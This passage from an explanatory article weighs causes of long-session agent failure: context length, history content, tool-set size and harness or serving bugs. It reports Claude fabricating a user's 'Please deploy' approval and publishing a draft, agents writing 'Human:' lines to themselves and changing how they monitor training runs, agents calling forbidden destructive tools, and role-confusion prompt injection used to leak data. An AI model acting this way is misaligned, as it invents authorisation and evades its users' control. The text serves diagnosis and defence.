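For each edit, the model was given only the current documents and one instruction in a new session, so its context did not grow from step to step as an agent's does. The documents still got worse because each session started from the previous session's output, including any errors. Restarting an agent therefore removes only the errors that exist solely in its context.

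Unlike in the running-total task, the results do not show that errors lead to more errors. GPT-5.4 lost about 6% of the score in the first round trip and less than 1% of what remained in the last. If a damaged document made further damage more likely, the losses should have grown. However, the team reused edits within a run, so the parts that some later edits would have damaged may already have been damaged. Most of the loss came from a few bad round trips, while others were nearly perfect, so a user who checked two or three edits could easily conclude that the model was safe.

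The benchmark also gave the models related documents that they did not need. Leaving these out barely changed GPT-5.4's score after two edits, but raised it from 71.5 to 77.8 after 20 edits. Breunig would call this effect of the extra documents "confusion". But the documents totaled 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, so removing them also made the context much shorter.

In a commentary, IBM attributes another of the study's results to context length. Four GPT models did worse when they had tools for reading files, writing files and running code. GPT-5.4's final score fell from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools multiplied the input tokens per task by two to five, and the researchers list long context as one likely cause of the decline. But those token counts are totals over all the calls in a task. GPT-5.4 made about eight tool calls and read 2.1 times as many tokens in total, so its context at a typical call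 was probably shorter with tools than without them.

After the paper attracted attention, the same three researchers published Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026). They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and said their simple set of tools did not represent commercial systems, which can check their own work between steps. They also noted that Python code lost less than 1% on average. Progress has been fast even on the existing benchmark, where GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart.

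### Failing runs grow longer

Developers often notice that their failed runs have longer contexts than their successful ones. The length may cause the failures, but failures also make contexts longer. When a tool call fails, the harness adds an error message to the context. The agent then adds more text as it investigates and tries again, whereas a successful agent would already have stopped.

Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) recorded both quantities in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*. They ran two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, in Claude Code on five benchmarks, with reasoning on and off. The table gives the average context size on GAIA.

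| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 34,600 | 40,600 |
| Gemma 4, no reasoning | 36,400 | 47,300 |
| Qwen3.6, reasoning | 45,600 | 64,700 |
| Qwen3.6, no reasoning | 44,900 | 62,400 |

Failed runs were longer than successful ones in all four cases, by between 17% and 42%. Yuan and colleagues trace the difference to failed tool calls, which leave error messages, stack traces and rejected edits in the context. The most extreme case was Gemma without reasoning on a set of data-analysis tasks. It attempted 2,757 file edits, 95% of which failed, and one run lasted 786 turns. With reasoning on, the same model averaged 18 turns on the same tasks instead of 109, so the long contexts must have come from how the model behaved.

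SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, was an exception: Gemma's successful runs without reasoning were longer than its failed ones, averaging 82,200 tokens compared with 72,300. Some programming work needs a lot of code and test output in the context, and an agent that gives up early will have a short context. If length alone caused failure, the successful runs should not have been longer.

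Neither pattern rules out a length effect. An error can lengthen the context, and the longer context can then make the next error more likely. A difficult task may also cause both long contexts and errors. The final length of a context does not show which came first, so it is more useful to compare context lengths just before the first error. If agents about to make their first error already have longer contexts than other agents at the same step of the same task, earlier errors cannot have caused the extra length.

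Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested models in *Vending-Bench*, a long simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine business by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Every model they tested had some runs that went badly wrong. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in strange loops from which they rarely recovered. The researchers found no clear correlation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up.

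This result counts against one version of the length explanation, in which an agent breaks down because its context window fills up and it starts losing old information. It is weaker evidence against context rot, which should set in gradually, long before the window is full. It fits the content view fairly well, since an agent can misread a delivery date at any point and then base later decisions on the mistake.

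### Comparing histories of equal length

Supporters of the length view can accept much of this evidence and still argue that length is the initial cause of failure. Earlier errors cannot explain an agent's first error. If a longer context makes that first error more likely, the content only worsens a problem that length caused.

They can also point to cases in which nothing in the context was wrong. Du and colleagues lowered Llama's scores with blank space alone. In DELEGATE-52, GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60 on documents of 10,000. The score is a share of the content, so a constant error rate per line would have given similar results at both sizes. (Splitting and merging a long ledger may be harder than doing the same with a short one, though.)

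Sinha's experiment is the best evidence that content matters more than length, but it used short contexts. The large models were nearly perfect after 100 turns with a clean history. Each turn contained little more than a word and a number, so the context was much shorter than that of an agent that has spent an hour reading web pages. The experiment shows that errors in the history reduce accuracy at a fixed length, but not that models would stay accurate with a clean history of 200,000 tokens.

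To tell whether content or length causes a real agent's mistakes, a developer would need two histories of equal length that lead up to the same decision. One would contain the failed calls and wrong guesses from an actual run. In the other, the developer would replace these with correct calls and results, then add neutral text until the token counts matched. The agent would take the next step many times from each history. If it made more mistakes after the first, the content would be responsible, because nothing else differs. Repeating the comparison at several lengths would show whether the agent also makes more mistakes as the clean history grows.

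The replacement text has to be believable. A model may react to an edited history just because the text does not read like its own work, and Sinha and colleagues had a version of this problem when their altered answers no longer matched the preceding reasoning. Different kinds of bad content also need separate tests. Chroma's study varied the number of distractors, and accuracy fell as they increased, according to hamel.dev's *P6*. Sinha's experiment covers only a model's own wrong answers. An outdated tool result is harder to detect than a wrong sum, because it was correct when the agent received it and its wording has not changed.

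## The case that large sets of tools cause errors

The third explanation for agents' errors is that a large set of tools makes bad choices more likely. Tool definitions are also part of the context, usually from the start of a run. If this explanation is right, disconnecting a server that the task does not need should make an agent more reliable, even in a short run with no earlier mistakes.

Connected tools can do harm in four ways:

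- Their definitions lengthen the context. This could lower accuracy even if the model never mixed up two tools.
- Similar tools compete. An agent with both "web_search" and "google_search" may pick the one that can't find what it needs.
- Names collide, as when two servers each offer a tool called "search" and the harness runs the wrong one.
- Each tool adds possible actions, and so possible mistakes. An agent with no way to delete files will never delete the wrong one.

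Shorter tool descriptions reduce context length, and adding the server's name to each tool's name prevents name collisions, but only removing a tool takes away an agent's ability to do harm with it.

### Accuracy as the catalogue grows

*LongFuncEval* (Kate, Pedapati et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and five open models, including Llama 3.1 70B, could produce the correct tool call from lists of different lengths. The researchers took 858 requests from an existing benchmark and added randomly chosen tools until the definitions filled between 8,000 and 120,000 tokens. Excluding Mistral Large, performance fell by 8% to 86% as the list grew, depending on the model and the set of requests. The researchers attribute the losses to badly formatted calls as well as hallucination, so a model may sometimes have chosen the right tool and still failed.

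The experiment increased tool count and context length together. Another test in the same study suggests that length caused some of the drop in performance. The researchers gave models a single tool result, such as a list of rental cars, and asked questions about it. The models had no tools to choose from, but as the result grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's performance fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by about 91%. Long lists of tool definitions may spread a model's attention in the same way.

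LongFuncEval also provides little evidence about small sets of tools. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical tool definition at roughly 200 tokens. At that size, even the shortest list in LongFuncEval would have held about 40 tools, and the longest about 600.

Gan and Sun (2025) tested a remedy in *RAG-MCP*. Their system searches an index of MCP servers for the one that best fits the user's request and shows the model only that server's tools. The tutorial site Machine Learning Mastery reports that this raised the share of correct choices from 13.6% to 43.1% and cut the prompt by more than half. The model was still wrong more often than right. As in LongFuncEval, the comparison changed several things at once: the model saw fewer tools, a shorter context and no competing tools from other servers.

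### Copilot's smaller toolset

The best-known evidence from a commercial product comes from GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, which had a much shorter list of about 40 built-in tools in the editor VS Code. GitHub kept 13 visible to the model, including those for reading and editing files, searching and using the terminal. It moved the rest into four groups, such as one for notebooks and one for testing, that the model can open when it needs them.

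GitHub credits a package of changes with raising success rates on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points when using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The package included software that predicts which groups of tools a request will need. GitHub also reports that giving agents the full set of built-in tools lowered success rates by 2 to 5 points on benchmarks including SWE-Lancer. Those agents ignored explicit instructions, misused tools and made unnecessary calls.

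Length is unlikely to explain much of this. At 200 tokens each, the 27 tools that GitHub moved would add about 5,400 tokens, which is small compared with the code and test output a coding agent reads. The extra choices more likely caused the harm.

A difference of 2 points could also be noise. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites a study in which repeated runs of a single tool-calling set-up differed by 18.9 points, and GitHub published no margins of error. GitHub also chose the 13 tools partly from performance data. If that data came from the same benchmarks, the selection would account for some of the gain. The result might also differ on notebook tasks, where agents need some of the hidden tools.

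### Similar tools and shared names

A single company can make its built-in tools distinct, but the developers of separate MCP servers rarely coordinate. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* reports that, across 1,470 working servers from two public registries, 775 tools had names that collided with others. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers, and many other tools had nearly the same name, such as "websearch", "web_search" and "search_web".

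These figures describe the registries, but a collision can affect an agent only if its user connects both servers. The harness then determines what happens. According to Microsoft, OpenAI's software kit for agents stops with an error, while Claude Code adds a prefix to each tool's name. A prefix does not help if the harness ignores it. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) describes a test of Cursor, a code editor, with two servers that each offered a tool with the same name. Cursor added prefixes but ran the tool that came first in its list, whichever one the model chose.

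Shared names can also lead a model to call a tool incorrectly. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) lists among its errors a call that goes to the right server but uses the arguments of a tool on another server. It also describes a security risk in which an untrusted server offers a tool called "delete_file" and receives calls meant for a trusted server.

Similarity between tools did little harm by itself in a test by Kamiński and colleagues, who had predicted that look-alike tools would cause at least 15 percentage points more wrong-server calls than randomly chosen ones. The actual difference was 0.6 points for both models they tried, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and success rates barely changed. In another test with five models, the rate of wrong-server calls stayed at about 1% even when every unnecessary tool shared its name with a tool on another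 server. However, the harness put the server's name in front of every tool's name, so no two names were identical. The result is good evidence for using prefixes, but it doesn't show what happens without them.

Repantis and colleagues found a larger effect with very short lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 87.1% of the time when it always saw five candidates, and 93.1% when a program adjusted the list's length to each request. The gap was wider, at 60.9% against 76.8%, when the search had ranked a wrong tool above the right one.

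Differences in scoring may explain part of the disagreement. The benchmarks that Repantis and colleagues used accept exactly one tool per request, although one benchmark contains both "calc_area_triangle" and "calculate_triangle_area". A model that picks the other function is marked wrong, even though it may still get the right area. A user would care about the confusion only if the two tools did different things. Kamiński and colleagues score the effect of a call and accept any tool they have listed as equivalent.

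### More tools, more possible actions

Microsoft uses the term "tool-space interference" for cases where tools that work well separately make an agent less effective when it has them together. Its main example adds GitHub's MCP server to Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which several agents share a task. The system can then reach GitHub through the server, a web browser or the command line. If one agent switches to another branch of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old branch, and the next agent may edit the wrong version even though both tools worked as intended. Microsoft expects this failure but did not measure how often it happens.

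Agents can also do direct damage with tools they don't need. Some tasks in Kamiński and colleagues' benchmark offered a destructive tool that the agent was not supposed to use. Agents called such a tool in 75 of 8,496 runs (0.9%). Calls this rare would hardly change an average success rate, but a company that ran such an agent a thousand times a day could expect about nine forbidden actions daily. Removing the tool prevents these actions, which is a good reason to remove it even if tool count has no effect on accuracy.

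Models can also call tools that do not exist, which is a separate problem. A long tool list might encourage this if the model gets a name partly wrong or combines two. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counted such calls in its benchmark, also called Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks and gave agents between 28 and 128 tools each. The leading models at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, rarely invented tools, even with an average of 70 available.

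For most models, runs with tool errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the difference was largest for GPT-5. But hard tasks could have caused both the errors and the failures. Li and colleagues expected unrelated servers to make tasks even harder, and they attached only useful servers in their main runs. The success rates from those runs, 38.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 30.6% for GPT-5, therefore don't measure how much harm an unnecessary server does.

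### Tool search and the tools it misses

Tool search retrieves definitions in three stages, according to Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses. They work roughly as follows:

1. The harness converts every tool's description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It does the same with the user's request, or with a query that the model writes.
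2. It ranks the tools by how close they are to the request and keeps the top few.
3. It adds the definitions of those tools to the context, and the model chooses among them.

GitHub gives an example of why ranking tools by embeddings helps. A user asks Copilot to fix a bug and merge the fix into another branch. Without the ranking, the model often opens the search, documentation and local Git tool groups, in that order, before it finds the merge tool in a fourth group. Each wrong group adds an extra call and another chance of failure. In GitHub's benchmarks, ranking by embeddings made the needed tool visible to the model in advance 94.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% when a language model selected the tools and 69.0% with the fixed default list.

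When this ranking misses the merge tool, Copilot's model can still find it by opening groups. But a model that sees only the tools a search returned cannot use one the search missed, however capable the model is. Tool search introduces this new kind of failure, and Kamiński and colleagues measured its effect on 150 tasks, using a catalogue of 1,168 tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models solved in a single attempt.

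| Tools shown to the model | Tasks with every needed tool in view | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pool that includes the needed tools | 100% | 37% | 43% | 44% | 54% |
| Top 4 from search | 37% | 17% | 21% | 18% | 23% |
| Top 8 from search | 48% | 21% | 25% | 24% | 31% |
| Top 16 from search | 63% | 24% | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| Top 32 from search | 75% | 29% | 35% | 37% | 40% |
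| All 1,168 tools | 100% | not tested | not tested | 36% | not tested |

The agents passed only one of the 1,905 attempts in which the search missed a needed tool. A miss is more likely when a task needs several tools. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each tool, independently of the others, it will find all the tools for a five-tool task only 59% of the time.

MiniMax M3 scored 12 points lower when shown the top eight tools than when shown the whole catalogue. Gan and Sun had found the opposite a year earlier, when retrieval more than tripled accuracy. Newer models may handle long lists better, and many of the tasks in the later study needed more than one tool, so retrieval was more likely to miss one.

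The search in this test ran once, on the user's original request. An agent that can search again is more likely to find the right tool, because it may only discover halfway through a task that it needs a currency converter. *MCP-Zero* (2025) lets the model ask for tools as it works, but the model still has to realise that a suitable tool might exist.

A longer shortlist is less likely to miss the right tool, but it also includes more wrong tools that the agent could choose. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to choose the shortlist's length for each request. On a benchmark with 3,251 tools, it found the right tool for 61.9% of requests, compared with 64.7% for a fixed list of five. However, it found 17% of the right tools that the search had ranked between 6th and 20th, which a list of five cannot include.

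### Agents that can see a hundred tools or more

Some developers think the problem has largely gone away. In *Tool-calling accuracy*, an engineer at the analytics company Fullstory describes raising the number of tools from a handful to a hundred, for single calls and longer sequences. A current frontier model stayed reliable, while an older and cheaper one became erratic. The engineer concludes that developers should worry less about tool count and more about poorly labelled data. In one case, an agent could not count new registrations because the relevant event was called something like "evt_4f2Complete".

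The article gives no success rates and does not name the models. The conclusion also benefits Fullstory, which sells the kind of data the article recommends. Still, the result is consistent with what Li and colleagues found about invented names, and the last row of Kamiński and colleagues' table reports a more careful test.

MiniMax M3 solved 44% of 150 tasks when it could see about eight tools and 36% when it could see the full catalogue of 1,168. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true loss could be near zero or nearly twice as large. The measured loss also combines the effects of length, similarity and extra actions, since the full catalogue made the prompt at least ten times as long as in any other condition.

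This partly supports the engineer's claim. MiniMax M3 ranked only sixth of the 24 models on the main benchmark, and a hundred tools would presumably have done less harm than 1,168. But the result comes from one model with one attempt per task. A loss of eight points would also matter to anyone running an agent in production, particularly if disconnecting a few servers could avoid it.

A server's tool definitions may also add less to the context than its tools' responses. In Microsoft's survey, half of the tools Microsoft managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one returned 557,766. A single call to that tool would overflow the context windows of most models then in use, even if it were the only tool connected.

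### Tools required and tools offered

Kamiński and colleagues found a much stronger relationship between success and the number of tools a task requires. Across all 24 models, the pass^3 score was 39% on tasks that needed one or two tools in sequence, 23% on those that needed three or four, and 13% on those that needed five or more. The drop was 26 points, compared with eight for making the whole catalogue visible.

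The comparison between the two sets of tools is stronger evidence than the comparison between chain lengths. MiniMax M3 attempted the same 150 tasks with both sets, so the tasks' difficulty was constant. Tasks with long chains of calls differ from those with short chains in other ways, such as how much information the agent has to combine. Success would also decline with chain length if every call had the same chance of error.

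The recorded failures suggest that unfinished work is a bigger problem than confusion between servers. Of the requirements that agents failed to meet, 49% involved values or evidence they never produced, and 32% involved required tools they never used successfully. Wrong arguments accounted for 18%, and calls to the wrong server for 1.5%. Agents may have overlooked some of the unused tools in the list, but the failures would be recorded the same way if the agents had stopped too early.

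Results from Toolathlon don't consistently show that longer tasks are harder. Li and colleagues sorted its tasks into three groups by the average number of turns that agents took. The group with the most turns was no harder overall than the middle group, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better on it than on the middle group. But an agent that gives up on a demanding task takes few turns, so chain length, which Kamiński and colleagues took from a successful run, is a better measure of what a task requires.

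On this evidence, the number of tools a task requires matters more than the number offered, provided the model has access to those it needs. Combining three calls into one tool would probably reduce errors on long tasks more than removing three unused tools.

### Where the limits of 20 and 40 tools come from

Advice to developers often includes a maximum number of tools. OpenAI recommends fewer than 20 functions at a time in its guide to function calling, which Microsoft quotes. But OpenAI calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells developers to measure performance with different numbers of functions. Its hard limit was 128.

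The figure of 40 probably comes from two products. *Proposal for an MCP-RAG System in Cursor IDE*, a user's post on Cursor's forum, says the editor supported up to 40 tools at the time. Copilot also had about 40 before GitHub shortened the list. Neither example shows that performance drops at 40, because Cursor's cap was a product setting and GitHub's published comparison covers only the full set and the 13-tool core. Machine Learning Mastery puts the drop at a lower number, roughly 10 to 15 tools.

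A universal limit on the number of tools is unlikely because tools and models differ so much. Twenty tools like those in Roig's tests would take up about 1,400 tokens, while 20 like those in Anthropic's example would take up 19,000. Twenty tools with clearly separate purposes should also be easier to choose among than five that all search the web. A limit that suits GPT-4o may be far too strict for a model released two years later.

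The best length for the list of tools shown to a model depends on the search method, even when the tools and requests are the same. When Repantis and colleagues' program used a keyword search over 370 functions, it showed the model 7.4 tools on average. With a more accurate search, it showed only 1.4, which was too few. Those shorter lists included the right tool for 85% of requests, compared with 97.5% for a fixed list of five.

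Most servers would not come near either limit on their own. Most of those in Microsoft's survey offered four tools or fewer, though the largest had 256 and GitHub's popular server had 91. To test whether those 91 tools cause errors apart from the tokens they add, a developer can run the same tasks with all 91 and with only the tools the tasks require, keeping the context length equal.

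## The case that the surrounding software is at fault

The first three explanations assume that the model received the right context but used it badly. The fourth is that some behaviour that looks like model confusion comes from a fault in the harness or the serving system (the servers and programs that run the model). Trimming the context or disconnecting tools would not fix such a fault, and a better model might not either.

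This explanation also predicts more trouble in long sessions, regardless of how well models read long texts. To answer one question, the harness only has to build a context and send it. A session that stays open for two days may also go through compaction, an expired cache, a restart, a software update and dozens of notices from background tasks. The code that handles each of these could drop, reorder or mislabel part of the context.

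### Reasoning that disappeared after a break

The best-documented case is from April 2026, when Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. One change involved the model's reasoning, which Claude Code normally keeps in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made its earlier edits and tool calls.

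Resuming a long session after a break is expensive. Anthropic caches recent context to make the next request cheaper, but clears the cache after a period of inactivity. In an extreme case described by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, a user returning after an hour to a context of 900,000 tokens would spend a significant part of their usage limit on the next message (InfoQ, 2026).

On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to make it cheaper to resume idle sessions. After an hour of inactivity, the harness was supposed to clear the old reasoning once and then go back to sending the full history. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. It set each request to Anthropic's API (the interface through which software reaches the model) to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current turn's reasoning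 was lost.

A bug kept removing blocks from Claude's history, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Some also found that their usage limits ran out unusually fast. Anthropic attributes this to the same bug, because the altered history no longer matched the cache.

From the outside, this bug would have looked very much like context rot. If there were a 2% chance at each turn that the user took a break of more than an hour, about 18% of sessions would have triggered the bug by turn 10 and 87% by turn 100, so long sessions would have misbehaved far more often than short ones. But the affected contexts were shorter than they should have been, so cutting more text from them would probably have made things worse.

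Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. An internal one changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by Anthropic staff. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

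At least one user often worked in idle sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case". Willison (2026) counted 11 Claude Code sessions that he had left open, after closing dozens more, and estimated that he spent more time prompting in such stale sessions than in new ones. Idle sessions may be a corner case in software tests, which usually start from a fresh session.

Agents sometimes lose earlier reasoning by design rather than through a fault. Anthropic's API removes reasoning from previous turns for all Haiku models and for older Opus and Sonnet models, but keeps it by default from Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards, according to documentation quoted in a LessWrong discussion alongside the post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. A developer who switches to a newer model in the same harness may therefore also change what the context contains.

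### A default setting and a line in the system prompt

The other two changes in April's postmortem were deliberate. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Users then said Claude Code felt less intelligent, and most of them never changed the setting back. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April.

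On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions sent with every request. The line told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one on a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line included, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

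This is weak evidence that the line did much harm. Anthropic gives no margin of error and does not say how many evaluations it ran. The more it ran, the more likely one was to show a small drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because both models got worse, and removing one line had little downside. The episode also shows how the explanations overlap. The instruction was part of the context, so the harm came from the context's content, but a software update had put it there. A user who had changed neither the task nor the model could still get different behaviour from one day to the next.

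The three changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Its account is stronger evidence than user reports because it identifies the exact changes and the versions that fixed them. The account does not include how many sessions lost their reasoning or how much worse they performed.

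### Short requests on long-context servers

Faults can also arise after a request has left the harness. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults from August and September of that year. In one, starting on 5 August, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a forthcoming context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

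Anthropic does not explain why those servers gave worse answers to short requests. But the case shows that a correlation between long-context features and errors does not prove that long contexts cause the errors. These requests had short contexts, and the configuration of the servers processing them had changed.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once the wrong server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-ups. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. Sticky routing makes retries misleading, because a user who tried again in the same session would probably have reached the same server and might have concluded that the model could not do the task. In a new session, the same request would probably have worked, and the first failure would have looked like bad luck.

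A second fault was easier to see. From 25 August, a misconfiguration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the reply, and others got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. To choose a token, a server first finds the most likely candidates. On Google's TPU chips, parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had noticed this problem in December 2024 when the temperature was 0 and added a workaround.

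In late August 2025, Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper compiler fault. A fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together). The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

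Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. Its evaluations had missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

### Claude's own words, credited to the user

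It is harder to say whether software is to blame when Claude treats its own words as the user's. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January. In one, Dwyer, a programmer who often lets coding agents act without asking permission, asked Claude for the five worst errors in a draft article. Claude listed five typos, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the draft, and when Dwyer asked about this, it insisted that he had written the message. In the other, Claude asked whether it should repeat a search for cheap flights, then answered in Dwyer's voice that the results were enough and that he would check the missing routes himself.

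Three months later, Dwyer blamed the harness in *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026). He thought it was labelling Claude's internal messages as the user's, which would explain why Claude was so confident. He had seen the problem a few times in a single day and then not again for months. This fits a fault introduced in one release and removed in another, although rare chance events can also cluster.

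After the article attracted attention, Dwyer added an update that casts doubt on his own explanation. Some readers had seen the same problem with other interfaces and models, including on ChatGPT's website, which a bug in Claude Code cannot explain. The problem also seemed to occur as conversations approached the limit of the context window. This could be due to the model, which may handle long contexts less well, or to the harness, which does more to the context at that point, such as compacting it.

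The LessWrong post describes a similar problem in agents monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, Claude Code sometimes wrote itself a message that began with "Human" and a colon, and then followed it, even when this meant changing how it monitored the run. The post's author and a colleague saw this with Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

The rival explanation is that the model itself is at fault. A language model can continue any text, including the user's half of a conversation, and a LessWrong commenter points out that models without chat training often write that half too. Special markers between messages normally prevent a chatbot from doing this. If it still writes a line that sounds like the user, it may later treat that line as the user's, even though the harness correctly labelled it as the model's.

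Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, provide evidence for that second step. They use "role confusion" to mean that a model infers who wrote a text from how it sounds and gives too little weight to its role label. To measure this, they placed the same web passages under each of five role labels (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool) and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the labels' effect on that activity.

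The researchers then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With no labels, the average was 83%. When the researchers put the entire conversation inside a user label, the probe's output still matched the style of the text rather than the label, with an 85% probability that the text was reasoning and only a 2% probability that it came from the user.

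The probe's measure of role confusion also predicted how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to trick an agent into leaking data, the success rate rose from 2% when measured confusion was lowest to 70% when it was highest.

"Please deploy" sounds like something a user would write, so role confusion could explain why Claude attributed it to Dwyer. But the probes need access to a model's internal activity, and Ye and colleagues used them on open models, so the results may not carry over to Claude. Role confusion also does not explain why Claude wrote the sentence, which could have a different cause from the later mistake about who wrote it.

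The harness can make a correct label less informative. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code threads with 17,305 entries under the user role and found that 86.7% were probably not typed by a person. Most of these were tool results, reminders and templates that Claude Code had inserted. A model that assumed a person typed everything under the user label would therefore be wrong about most of these entries. To tell which ones a person typed, it has to use other cues, such as style.

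In a May 2026 case involving the code editor Cursor, both explanations were partly right. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it* (2026), a user of Opus 4.7 reported messages that he had never sent, including one that chose option B from a list the agent had offered. Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. First, the editor sometimes told the model that a complete reply had been interrupted and should be continued. Second, the model repeated the markers that Cursor placed around user messages, and because the software did not neutralise them, the repeated text could look like a real message. Together, the bugs caused a loop of repeated requests that counted against the user's quota. Staff later said that newer versions had made the false interruptions much less common, but that they were still working on the fake user messages.

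### Evidence that would settle the dispute

In many cases, the request that the harness sent to the model just before the mistaken action would show whether the harness or the model was at fault. A screenshot is not enough, because it shows how the harness displayed a message to the user, which may differ from how it labelled the message for the model.

| What the request contains | Likely cause |
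|---|---|
| Claude's sentence under the user role | The harness mislabelled it |
| Claude's sentence under the assistant role | The model misread a correct label |
| An automatic notice under the user role, then Claude's sentence under the assistant role | The model misread the label, and the notice may have prompted it |

A developer could test whether a notice contributed by changing its label and running the same step many times. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* describes a feature, introduced with Claude Opus 4.8, that lets a harness send an instruction partway through a conversation under the system role. If false approvals became rarer when the notice had the system label, the old label was part of the problem. The developer could test for role confusion by rewording Claude's sentence to sound less like a user without changing the sentence's label.

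Anthropic does not appear to have explained Dwyer's cases, and neither of its postmortems mentions them. The nearest thing to an explanation is a June 2026 fix listed in the release notes for Claude Code. The harness had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input, so those messages could approve a pending action. This confirms that Claude Code could treat a program's messages as the user's, but the messages did not come from Claude.

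A note from July comes closer to showing that the software is at fault. Anthropic changed the notices about background tasks to state explicitly that no human input has occurred. The change was meant to stop Claude Code acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This wording is consistent with a model inventing an approval after an automatic notice, as in the monitoring loops on LessWrong. But Anthropic does not say in the note what produced the approvals, and a clearer notice could help whether the original fault lay in the harness or the model.

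The labels have kept changing. Newer versions of Claude Code began to send system messages in the middle of conversations, where vLLM, a program for running models on one's own servers, accepted only user and assistant messages. vLLM rejected the requests, and Syraxius, in *[Bugfix][Anthropic] Normalize Claude Code system messages*, proposed a fix. In November, Anthropic (2026) made the opposite change for text that a mod (an add-on to Claude Code) attaches to a user's prompt. That text now stays in the user's turn instead of going out as a system message. Anyone investigating a misattributed message therefore needs to know which version of the harness was running.

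### Signs of a software fault

A software fault often begins at a specific time. Willison quotes a status notice in which Anthropic dated a decline in Claude Opus 4.1 to between 17:30 UTC on 25 August 2025 and 02:00 UTC on 28 August. Context rot would not suddenly begin for users whose tasks and contexts had stayed the same.

The date a problem began can mislead on its own, however, because releases are so frequent. *What Claude Code Has Changed in the Past Two Months* (2026) counts 58 releases of Claude Code in the 60 days from 21 May to 19 July, so almost any problem that began in that period would have begun within a day or two of a release. Of the 1,084 changes listed, 687 were bug fixes, though the article cautions that this is not a defect rate. There is stronger evidence against a release if the problem goes away when the developer reinstalls the previous version and comes back with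 the new one.

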